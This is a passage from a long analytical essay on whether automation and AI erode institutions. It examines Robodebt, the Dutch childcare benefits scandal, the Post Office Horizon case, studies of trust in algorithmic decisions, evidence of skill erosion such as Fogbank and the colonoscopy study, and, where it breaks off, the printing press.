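Averaging is reliable only for people whose income never changes. In government data reported by The Conversation, only about 5% of people on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year, and less than 3% of those on youth payments did. The department had used averaging before, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement. The law did not support debts based on averaging alone, because the government had to show that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight. The scheme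 in effect moved the burden of proof to the recipient, as the legal magazine LSJ explains. That burden was heavy because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry by the financial regulator APRA. Some people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

Estimates of the number of victims differ because they measure different things. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million of this, from 381,000 people. The government that later apologised put the number of victims above 500,000. Some people went without food to pay, and mothers told the inquiry about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

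Officials had legal warnings before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Australia's anti-corruption commission later found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services while preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, as Information Age reports. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals also rejected averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But those rulings were unpublished and binding only in the individual case. Human Services did not appeal to the level where it might have lost in public, so it could cancel one person's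 debt and keep sending letters to everyone else.

The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it cancelled such debts and settled a class action. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The anti-corruption commission examined six people and found that two had acted corruptly. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it cleared Morrison, who had started the scheme as minister and later became prime minister, and blamed the departments for the misleading advice he received.

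In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion, more than the unlawful debts it had tried to collect. The welfare system kept paying benefits throughout.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

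The Dutch government pays parents a childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority later checks whether they qualified for it. A fraud case that made headlines in 2013 led politicians to demand tougher checks. The tax authority began using a self-learning model that gave each application a risk score, and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and how the officials who reviewed an application were not told why its score was high.

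Most of the financial damage, however, came from a rule that people applied. If parents could not document part of what they had paid towards childcare, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit instead of the disputed part. A parent who had received €10,000 and lacked proof of €200 could owe €10,000. The authority refused payment plans to people it accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence, often without examining their cases closely. Many families fell into debt they could not repay, and some lost their homes.

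The government at first expected to compensate about 26,000 parents, but has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. In a footnote to their draft, Hartzog and Silbey write that AI falsely accused 30,000 Dutch parents of fraud. This overstates the software's role, since the model did not create the all-or-nothing rule and selected only some of the people whom officials investigated. Other investigations began with suspicions about a particular childcare agency and covered all of its customers.

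Warnings from inside and outside the benefits office failed. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote in an internal memo that the office had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The National Ombudsman made a similar recommendation in public that year. The highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents could lose even when a human judge heard their case. The court later acknowledged that it had accepted the rule for too long.

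The journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis and Pieter Klein and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept pressing for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), which found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The report criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The data protection regulator separately found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and fined it €2.75 million.

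Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte's party then won the most seats and he returned as prime minister. Omtzigt founded a party that promised better government, and it won 20 of the 150 seats in 2023. The benefits office split from the tax authority but stayed within the finance ministry and kept paying benefits. The scandal brought down a cabinet and changed party politics, but the institutions through which voters could respond still worked.

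### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office's Horizon system was accounting software from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm, installed in branches from 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of the branches and had to make good any shortfall in the accounts. Faults in Horizon made it report shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office, not the software, decided to demand the money, dismiss people and prosecute many of them for theft or false accounting.

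Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them. In July 2025 the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the affair, and that about 10,000 were eligible for redress.

A change in the law had made the accused easier to convict. Under a 1984 act, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had called it burdensome and ineffective. The courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. That presumption is sensible for a speedometer or a clock, but Horizon was a large networked system with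 faults that appeared only in some branches at some times. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have revealed these faults, and the sub-postmasters had no access to them. The Post Office also told many sub-postmasters who called for help that nobody else had the problem.

The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. In 2013 forensic accountants hired by the Post Office reported faults, and one of its lawyers, Simon Clarke, warned that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but for years it did not tell people already convicted about these problems.

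A group of 555 claimants led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates finally forced the evidence into the open. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but most of the others stood until a television drama in January 2024 caused a public outcry. Parliament then passed an act that cleared hundreds of people at once. Legislators do not normally overturn court verdicts, but ministers justified the act by saying that the courts would have taken too long.

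The government paid more than £1 billion in redress. The Post Office survived and was still using a later version of Horizon in 2025.

### Did automation do the damage?

All three cases support part of the claim that automation short-circuits decisions. A single faulty rule or program affected thousands of people before anyone corrected it, and each of them had to contest it alone. A caseworker who checks a debt by hand has a chance to notice that the sum makes no sense. Robodebt removed that chance, and officials using the Dutch model investigated people without knowing why it had flagged them.

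When it mattered, people knew what was wrong or could have found out. Australian officials had legal advice against income averaging, and Dutch judges read the all-or-nothing rule and upheld it. The Post Office paid for an investigation and then resisted its findings. Software made it easier for these organisations to believe they were right, and officials with budgets and careers to protect chose to keep believing it. The Dutch case would have been nearly as cruel with paper files.

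None of the failures involved generative AI, so they are an imperfect test. Hartzog and Silbey count automated decision systems as AI, alongside chatbots and facial recognition, so at least Robodebt and the Dutch model fall roughly within their argument. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises their paper and suggests that its criticism is really about generative systems. If so, the older cases could understate the danger. Robodebt followed a rule that fits into one sentence, and once lawyers saw it, they could show that it was illegal. A language model that assesses a claim follows no rule that anyone could write down. It will readily generate reasons for its answer, but they may not be what produced it.

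Generative AI could also help people challenge automated decisions. Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because people needed skill and old payslips to appeal. Someone who receives a similar debt letter today can have a chatbot draft the appeal, so the difficulty of appealing would protect the department much less. However, a chatbot would not have given the sub-postmasters the error records they needed.

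Courts, inquiries and journalists exposed all three failures, which suggests that the wider institutions could still correct an organisation that had stopped responding to complaints. This evidence is limited, because failures that nobody exposed do not become well known. The same selection bias weakens Hartzog and Silbey's argument, since a benefit system that calculates correctly for 30 years does not become well known either. Correction was also slow: Robodebt continued for about three years after heavy criticism, and the High Court's ruling came ten years after *Computer Weekly*'s first article.

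In each country, the organisation at fault lost much of its reputation but kept performing its main function, so it at most declined and did not collapse. Hartzog and Silbey could answer that the next failure will be harder to expose if judges, auditors and reporters also depend on AI. That is a fair worry, because the sub-postmasters got justice only when someone outside the Post Office examined the software independently. The three cases cannot settle it, because their investigators did not depend on AI.

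### Whether people accept automated decisions

Hartzog and Silbey expect people to reject a machine's decisions because nobody has explained the reasons to them. Experiments show that whether people reject a decision depends on what it is and how the organisation handles it.

In a 2018 experiment, Min Kyung Lee told some participants that an algorithm had made a managerial decision and others that a person had. Participants found the two about equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but they thought the algorithm less fair for hiring and evaluating staff, and doubted that it could judge people. *In AI we trust?* (Araujo et al., 2020) reports how a sample of the Dutch population judged hypothetical decisions about health, justice and the media. On average, they rated automated decisions as no worse than those of human experts, and sometimes better, although many also worried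 about the risks.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) found that Americans saw court proceedings as fairer before a human judge than before an AI. The gap narrowed when the AI gave the parties a hearing and its decision was easier to interpret. In some comparisons, people thought an AI that offered these things was about as fair as a human judge who did not. People seem to care a good deal about whether the decision-maker listens and explains its decision, which counts against the idea that they object to machines as such.

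Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's experiments in the Netherlands support the same conclusion. He asked people about an automated visa refusal and an automated suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised their trust in it more reliably than making the algorithm open to inspection. This result is useful but a little worrying, because a plausible explanation can raise trust in a bad decision.

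Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman's *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022) compared how legitimate people found hypothetical company decisions with good and bad outcomes. Notices and impact assessments did little to make the decisions seem more legitimate. The chance to appeal helped when the outcome was bad, but most of this benefit disappeared if the algorithm had relied on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as race. Robodebt let people object and the Dutch model had used nationality, so it is not surprising that formal procedures failed to make either system seem legitimate.

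An algorithm's mistake may also reduce trust more widely than a person's. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung ran 13 studies in which people read about failures in government services. People were more inclined to expect errors from other algorithms after an algorithm's error than from other officials after an official's error, apparently because they saw algorithms as more alike than people. If this holds outside the laboratory, one scandal could reduce trust in automated services that had not failed.

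In nearly all of these studies, participants imagined a decision, often about a stranger. Someone who has just lost their income may react differently, and few of the studies lasted long enough to show whether participants complied.

### Trust after the scandals

Surveys of real trust are less informative because other events could also have affected the results. Dutch trust in the government fell steeply in 2021, when the cabinet resigned. But trust had risen to an unusually high level early in the pandemic, and 2021 also brought a curfew, riots and the longest coalition negotiations in the country's history. In Australia, trust in the national government was higher in the OECD's 2023 survey than in its 2021 survey, although the Royal Commission had published its findings only months before the later one. A new government had taken office between the two surveys, and people may have blamed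 its predecessor.

British trust in the courts fell between 2023 and 2025, the same period in which a television drama made Horizon's victims famous. The scandal may have contributed to the fall, since the courts had convicted innocent people, but the long queue of criminal cases may have contributed too. National figures could also hide severe damage to trust among the victims, who are a small share of the population. A better study would compare people who received a false debt notice with similar people who did not, to see whether those who received one still apply for benefits they are entitled to.

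### Perlman's objection

In January 2026 Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"*. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he questions the baseline against which Hartzog and Silbey compare institutions that use generative AI. They seem to have in mind institutions as they ought to work, with transparent courts and universities devoted to free inquiry. Real institutions often fall short of this, so he thinks *How AI Destroys Institutions* overstates some risks and neglects cases in which AI could improve a flawed institution. He does not argue that AI is harmless, and he considers confident predictions of utopia no better founded than predictions that AI will destroy institutions.

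Perlman's clearest example is legal help. A chatbot's imperfect advice looks bad beside a competent lawyer's, but many people cannot afford a lawyer and would otherwise get no advice. Perlman asks researchers to examine particular uses of AI in particular institutions. He disclosed that he used the chatbot Claude to help draft the response, though he said nearly all the points were his own.

The law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for the online journal Jotwell. He thinks the question of a baseline somewhat misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care more about the social process inside an institution than about its output. On his reading, the two sides disagree about how to handle risk. Perlman wants to weigh the harms against the benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey consider the harms so catastrophic and irreversible that precaution should come first. Horwitz adds that respect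 for hierarchy and institutional roles was already fading before AI, which he compares to an accelerant on a house already on fire.

Precaution is a reasonable response to irreversible harm, but somebody first has to show that the harm is likely and cannot be undone. The slowly corrected cases in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain did serious harm to people, much of it permanent, but the institutions recovered at least in part. Perlman's question can also be answered, and the answer does not always favour AI. For Robodebt, the baseline was a caseworker who checked a discrepancy before claiming a debt, and the automated system was plainly worse. By contrast, in a study by Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021), Black Americans who read about a police force with few Black officers became more likely to prefer a traffic camera to the realistic alternative, an officer they had reason to distrust.

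Hartzog and Silbey do not appear to have published a direct reply. They partly anticipated the objection in their draft, conceding that institutions had been "fragile and ineffective for some time" and that removing AI would not necessarily fix them. In March 2026 they discussed the paper with Alan Rozenshtein of the law and security site Lawfare in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026). The summary of that conversation mentions a tension between their sweeping diagnosis and their more modest remedies, and a case for tools built for a particular institution instead of general-purpose ones. If a well-designed tool can be safe, then AI in general is not fatal to institutions, and the claim becomes one about how organisations choose and use their systems. But Hartzog and Silbey kept their original verdict on current AI systems in the abstract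 of their June 2026 revision.

### How automation could make officials more accountable

Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson try to say which uses would be acceptable in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025). They worry about "ethics sinks", arrangements in which a bureaucracy does something wrong and nobody in it is responsible. Hartzog and Silbey quote their three conditions for avoiding this:

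1. Clear and just lines of accountability lead to a human being.
2. The people who work with a system can verify that it is functioning correctly.
3. The organisation uses AI only where this does not impair its legitimacy or its stewardship, meaning its care for what the public has entrusted to it.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that under these conditions AI could make a bureaucracy more transparent as well as faster. A system that records each step of a decision can leave better evidence than an official's memory. An auditor could also run the same case through the system twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, a test that is much harder to run on a caseworker.

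The conditions fit the historical failures well. Sub-postmasters could not verify Horizon's figures, and Dutch officials could not verify a risk score without knowing what it was based on. Robodebt had identifiable ministers and managers, but accountability between two departments was weak enough for an official in one to mislead an official in the other. It would also have failed the legitimacy condition from the start, because it claimed debts without legal authority.

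Hartzog and Silbey reply that these safeguards are unrealistic, because people under pressure to save money or finish quickly will take the shortcut, and rules meant to prevent this usually get weakened. Their argument has some support from the Post Office, which failed for years to disclose evidence that might help the accused, although it had a duty to do so. But it could do this partly because the law let a court presume that its computer was right. Safeguards an organisation enforces on itself are therefore much weaker than ones its opponents can enforce, for example by refusing to pay a debt until the agency produces evidence for each fortnight, or by demanding a system's error records before trial.

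Britain has begun to consider a change of this kind. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether courts should continue to presume that computers work. It is hard to decide which devices prosecutors should have to prove reliable. If they had to do this for every device, a routine drink-driving case could turn into a dispute about the breathalyser's software and take up time that courts are already short of.

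## Loss of expertise inside institutions

Most safeguards against faulty automated decisions need someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. An official cannot verify a debt, and a judge cannot question a program's output, without understanding the work behind it. Skill erosion is the loss of ability when people stop doing, or never learn, a task that a machine performs. Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to cause skill erosion even where its answers are right.

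### Forgetting and never learning

Experienced staff lose skills they no longer use. Newcomers may never acquire them, because people usually learn on simple tasks, and those are often the easiest to automate. A junior lawyer learns to spot a dangerous contract partly by reading hundreds of harmless ones. If software reviews those contracts instead, the firm saves money immediately but may have fewer capable senior lawyers ten years later.

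People can usually refresh a forgotten skill with practice, but those who never learned it need a teacher, and the people able to teach it eventually retire.

Neither loss necessarily affects output while the machine works and the tasks stay familiar. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) calls this "capability masking". Managers see plausible AI-written work and conclude that AI has replaced the skill behind it, so they hire fewer people. But the people who used to do that work also diagnosed unusual faults, remembered why a system worked as it did and trained their successors. Few organisations measure any of this, so they may notice the loss only when something breaks.

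Rohde offers a theory without new data and draws mainly on software development. He does cite a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how AI tools affect their performance.

### Why the loss shows late

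A simple illustration shows how long skill erosion can stay hidden. The numbers are invented. Each year a worker loses 10% of their skill, and practice adds 10 units multiplied by the share of the work that people still do:

skill next year = 0.9 × skill this year + 10 × share of work done by people

Skill settles at the level where the yearly gain equals the yearly loss, which is 100 if people do all the work and 20 if a machine does 80% of it. The table shows skill over time for an experienced worker who starts at 100 and for newcomers who start at zero.

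| Years | Experienced worker, 80% automation | Newcomer, 80% automation | Newcomer, no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 92 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 67 | 8 | 41 |
| 10 | 48 | 13 | 65 |
| 20 | 30 | 18 | 88 |

After five years the experienced worker still has about two-thirds of their skill, so a manager could reasonably think automation has done little harm. But the newcomer has only a fifth of the skill they would otherwise have had. The office may therefore seem fine until its older staff retire, and then deteriorate quickly.

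The illustration probably exaggerates the loss of expertise, for two reasons. People tend to relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it. And if the machine handles the routine cases, the remaining 20% may be the difficult ones, from which people learn more per hour, at least if they already know the basics.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s and, from 2000, needed it again to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the production plant, except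 for a pilot facility that made small test quantities.

The NNSA knew that this was one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime and consider a substitute material. But the new plant started about a year late, partly because the site had not built a manufacturing facility for 30 years. The pilot plant lost its funding for a time to other weapons programmes. The agency shelved the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. It had itself warned, in a review of an earlier warhead programme, that such assumptions are often wrong.

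In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches of the new material. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready. This was roughly 2% of what the agency then expected the whole W76 programme to cost.

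TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts a 2009 article by Los Alamos National Laboratory that explains part of the difficulty of remaking Fogbank. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank was purer than the original. The warhead needed the impurity, so they had to change the process to put it back. The records evidently did not make clear that the impurity mattered.

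The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make FOGBANK. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any complex new production line runs into such problems, though it conceded that retirements had made the task harder. The Center read the GAO report as evidence of terrible management, not of missing expertise. Some people also had an interest in making the loss sound serious because, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, it was used as an argument for designing new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones.

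Both explanations are probably right. Better management would have given the agency time to relearn the process, but it had to relearn it because the people who knew it had gone. Fogbank is only a partial precedent for AI because no machine took over the work. Production stopped, so nobody practised the process or learned it. The case suggests that a wealthy organisation can recover a lost skill, but doing so may take most of a decade and go wrong even when managers anticipate the problem.

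### The accountants who relied on their software

A closer precedent comes from an accounting firm in Northern Europe, where software did take over work that people had practised. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews with 16 people at the firm, its software supplier and a trade association. The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and did the accounts of many other companies. Its work included recording how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value over time. Tax rules and accounting rules treat this loss differently, so accountants have to track the difference over many years.

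In 2008 the firm adopted a program that did almost all of this automatically. It worked so well that the accountants stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. The firm had taken precautions. It sent one accountant to outside training to pass the knowledge on, and the program included explanations of its calculations. But at least one colleague often stopped paying attention during the internal training, and the accountants rarely used the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may even have encouraged reliance on the program, because people felt they could always look things up.

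In 2015 managers replaced the program with a more general system to simplify the firm's IT. The accountant with the outside training left soon after. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences in depreciation, which the old program had done automatically. Some of the accountants had not known this was necessary. The firm had to call in the old program's supplier to trace the errors.

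Some of the firm's staff had forgotten skills, and others had never learned them. An accountant with long experience of the task felt unsure how to do it by hand, while two others had joined around the time the program arrived and never learned the finer points. To recover, staff worked out from old files what the program had done, studied the tax rules, took compulsory courses and wrote manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. Recovery was much faster than in the illustration, partly because the head of the unit, the supplier and outside trainers still knew the task well.

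The study relies on what people remembered, and nobody tested the accountants before or after. It covers a single firm, which the researchers came across by chance. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reported that the firm used the program for over a decade, while the later paper says seven years. *AI Debris* argues more generally that skill does not return by itself when an organisation withdraws an AI system, but it cites this same firm, so it adds no independent evidence. Similar losses could be common in firms that never switched their software off, but nobody there would have had reason to notice.

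### Doctors after three months with AI

The most widely discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Because the AI was switched on only on some days, the study could compare 795 examinations from roughly the three months before it arrived with 648 unassisted ones from roughly the three months after.

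The detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

A change of habit seems more likely than the loss of so much experience in three months, because a doctor who expects the AI to mark a growth may search the screen less carefully. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI assistance. If habit is the cause, doctors might recover quickly.

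AI may not have caused the fall, since the study had no comparison group of centres without AI. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they were surprised to see a larger fall at centres with higher initial detection rates. Chance alone could produce this pattern, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

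Even if the effect is real, AI may still benefit patients overall. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. A clinic that always uses AI would therefore probably find more adenomas than before, but a clinic where the AI is often unavailable might find fewer.

### Programmers who learn with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a paper by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published by the AI company Anthropic, reports a randomised experiment on learning with AI. Fifty-two mostly junior programmers worked on two tasks that used an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and others without, and then all took a quiz without AI. The AI users averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the rest. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check a machine's work. The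 AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Programmers who let the AI write the code or fix the errors mostly scored below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations scored 65% or more. More curious programmers might have done well anyway, so this does not prove that asking for explanations caused the better scores. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not show how long the gap would last. But because the experiment assigned the AI at random, its evidence that AI can impair learning is stronger than the colonoscopy study's evidence that AI makes experts worse.

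### Fewer first jobs

Newcomers also miss out on training if nobody hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

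Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found a similar pattern in CVs and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. Firms that adopted generative AI later employed fewer junior staff than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer rather than because they dismissed more.

Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers with official records and found that AI chatbots had practically no effect on earnings or hours. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that prospects in American occupations exposed to AI had begun to worsen in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Interest rates were rising then, and the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom was ending. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that their result holds even when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs. The technology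 sector alone is therefore less likely to explain the decline, but their reply does not account for its apparent start before ChatGPT's release.

Unemployment can lead to a shortage of senior staff many years later. Each firm has some reason to ignore that danger, because it pays for the training of people who may then leave for a competitor. If every firm waits for others to do the training, the whole profession runs short of senior staff.

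### Thresholds that are hard to reverse

In the illustration above, skill always returns once people practise again. In some economic models from 2026, it may not. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to solve unfamiliar problems as a quantity *z* between 0 and 1, which changes at the rate:

η × *s* × *z*^γ × (1 − *z*) − ρ × (1 − *s*) × *z*

Here *s* is how much people explore, such as by diagnosing faults and testing alternatives. AI that supplies ready answers reduces *s*. η is the rate at which exploration builds ability, and ρ is the rate at which unused ability fades. Battu also assumes that γ is greater than 1, so exploration builds little ability where there is little to begin with, for instance because no mentors are left.

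With moderate AI use, ability settles at a high level as long as it starts above a certain threshold. If it starts below the threshold, it drains away towards zero. As AI use rises, the high level falls and the threshold rises until they meet. Beyond that point, ability drains away wherever it starts. Battu's example values give these results:

| AI use, from 0 to 1 | Level at which ability settles | Threshold for avoiding collapse |
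|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | None: ability drains away from any level |

In this example, raising AI use from 0 to 0.5 reduces ability by about a quarter, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 eventually eliminates it. The loss is also hard to reverse. If ability has fallen to 0.2, reducing AI use from 0.6 to 0.5 does not help, because the threshold for recovery is then 0.29. Giving up AI entirely would lower the threshold to 0.05, so it would fail to restore ability only once almost all of it had gone.

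A related 2026 model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar concerns the knowledge a community shares. In the model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to that shared knowledge. If AI gives such good personal advice that they stop making the effort, the shared knowledge can collapse.

Battu proves that the equation produces a threshold, but does not prove that the equation describes real organisations. The example values do not come from data. If γ were less than 1, ability would recover smoothly. The model also assumes that AI replaces exploration, and Battu shows that the results reverse if AI leads people to explore more.

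The accounting firm's staff recovered from a low level of skill, which is some evidence against such a trap. But they relied on people elsewhere who still knew the task. If an entire profession lost a skill at the same time, it would have nobody to learn from, so Battu's assumption about γ is more plausible for professions than for single firms.

### When a lost skill matters

Institutions have survived the loss of many skills. Losing a skill need not harm them if a tool has made it obsolete or if textbooks preserve it well enough for people to relearn it. Offices no longer need clerks with beautiful handwriting, and most people who drive an automatic car will never need to change gear themselves. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed the training in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation.

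The objection is weaker for skills that depend on unwritten experience, as Fogbank showed. Organisations can learn from such a loss, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes its research archive and new ways of teaching weapons knowledge. But the problem can recur, and TWZ reports that in 2020 a GAO official told Congress that future warheads would need explosives the NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

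A second objection is that AI can teach workers as well as replace them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer service staff who received AI suggestions. When the system went down, staff who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it.

The effect of AI on learning depends partly on the tool's design. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did 17% worse in an exam without it than those who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm but did not improve exam results. AI teaching therefore looks most promising where the tool makes people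 think and they have a reason to learn. It may do little for busy professionals, who can ignore explanations as the accountants did.

The third objection is that losing a skill matters only if the machine fails or someone has to judge its work. This is right for tasks whose results are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a timetable puts two classes in the same room at the same time, even if they could not have drawn it up. But no quick test shows whether a legal judgment, a tax assessment or a diagnosis is correct, and the person affected may have a right to challenge it. A second AI could help by checking the first if the two made different mistakes, but someone would still have to decide between them when they disagreed.

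The objection also doesn't apply to rare emergencies. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to deal with the most difficult situations while depriving them of the practice they need. As machines become more reliable, such situations become rarer and people are less prepared for them. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died.

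Airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. A court or agency could do something similar by giving staff a random sample of cases to decide without AI. In the illustration, raising the share of human work from 20% to 40% would raise the level at which skill settles from 20 to 40, though staff would also have to do twice as much work. The sample would also show managers whether staff could still do the job, which they cannot tell from backlogs and processing times.

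## Loss of trusted sources of information

Even expert staff need reliable evidence, and much of it comes from outside their organisation. Courts rely on records, recordings and witnesses, elections depend on published counts, and health agencies need figures on disease and vaccine safety. These sources settle disputes only if both sides accept them. Someone who loses a case has little reason to respect a judgment based on a video they believe is fake.

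Rival parties do not have to agree on much, and can despise each other's newspapers while accepting the same election count. But if a party's supporters reject the count, correct procedures may not persuade them. After the 2020 US presidential election, judges rejected nearly all of the about 60 lawsuits challenging the result, yet about two-thirds of Republicans still told pollsters that Joe Biden had not won legitimately. This happened two years before ChatGPT was released, so this kind of failure does not require generative AI.

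A new medium can weaken shared sources of information by letting challengers reach the public directly, or by taking away the income or attention that sustained those sources. Challengers may leave people better informed if the old source was wrong, but lost income does harm even when the source was accurate.

### The printing press and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, when the Catholic Church was Western Europe's main authority on religious truth. The Church welcomed the press and ordered prayer books, papal decrees and indulgences, which promised to reduce the punishment for sins. In 1517 Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences in his Ninety-five Theses, and printers in several cities soon published them. By 1520 Luther's 30 publications had sold over 300,000 copies. Most people could not read, but a typical pamphlet had about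 eight pages and could be read aloud to a crowd.

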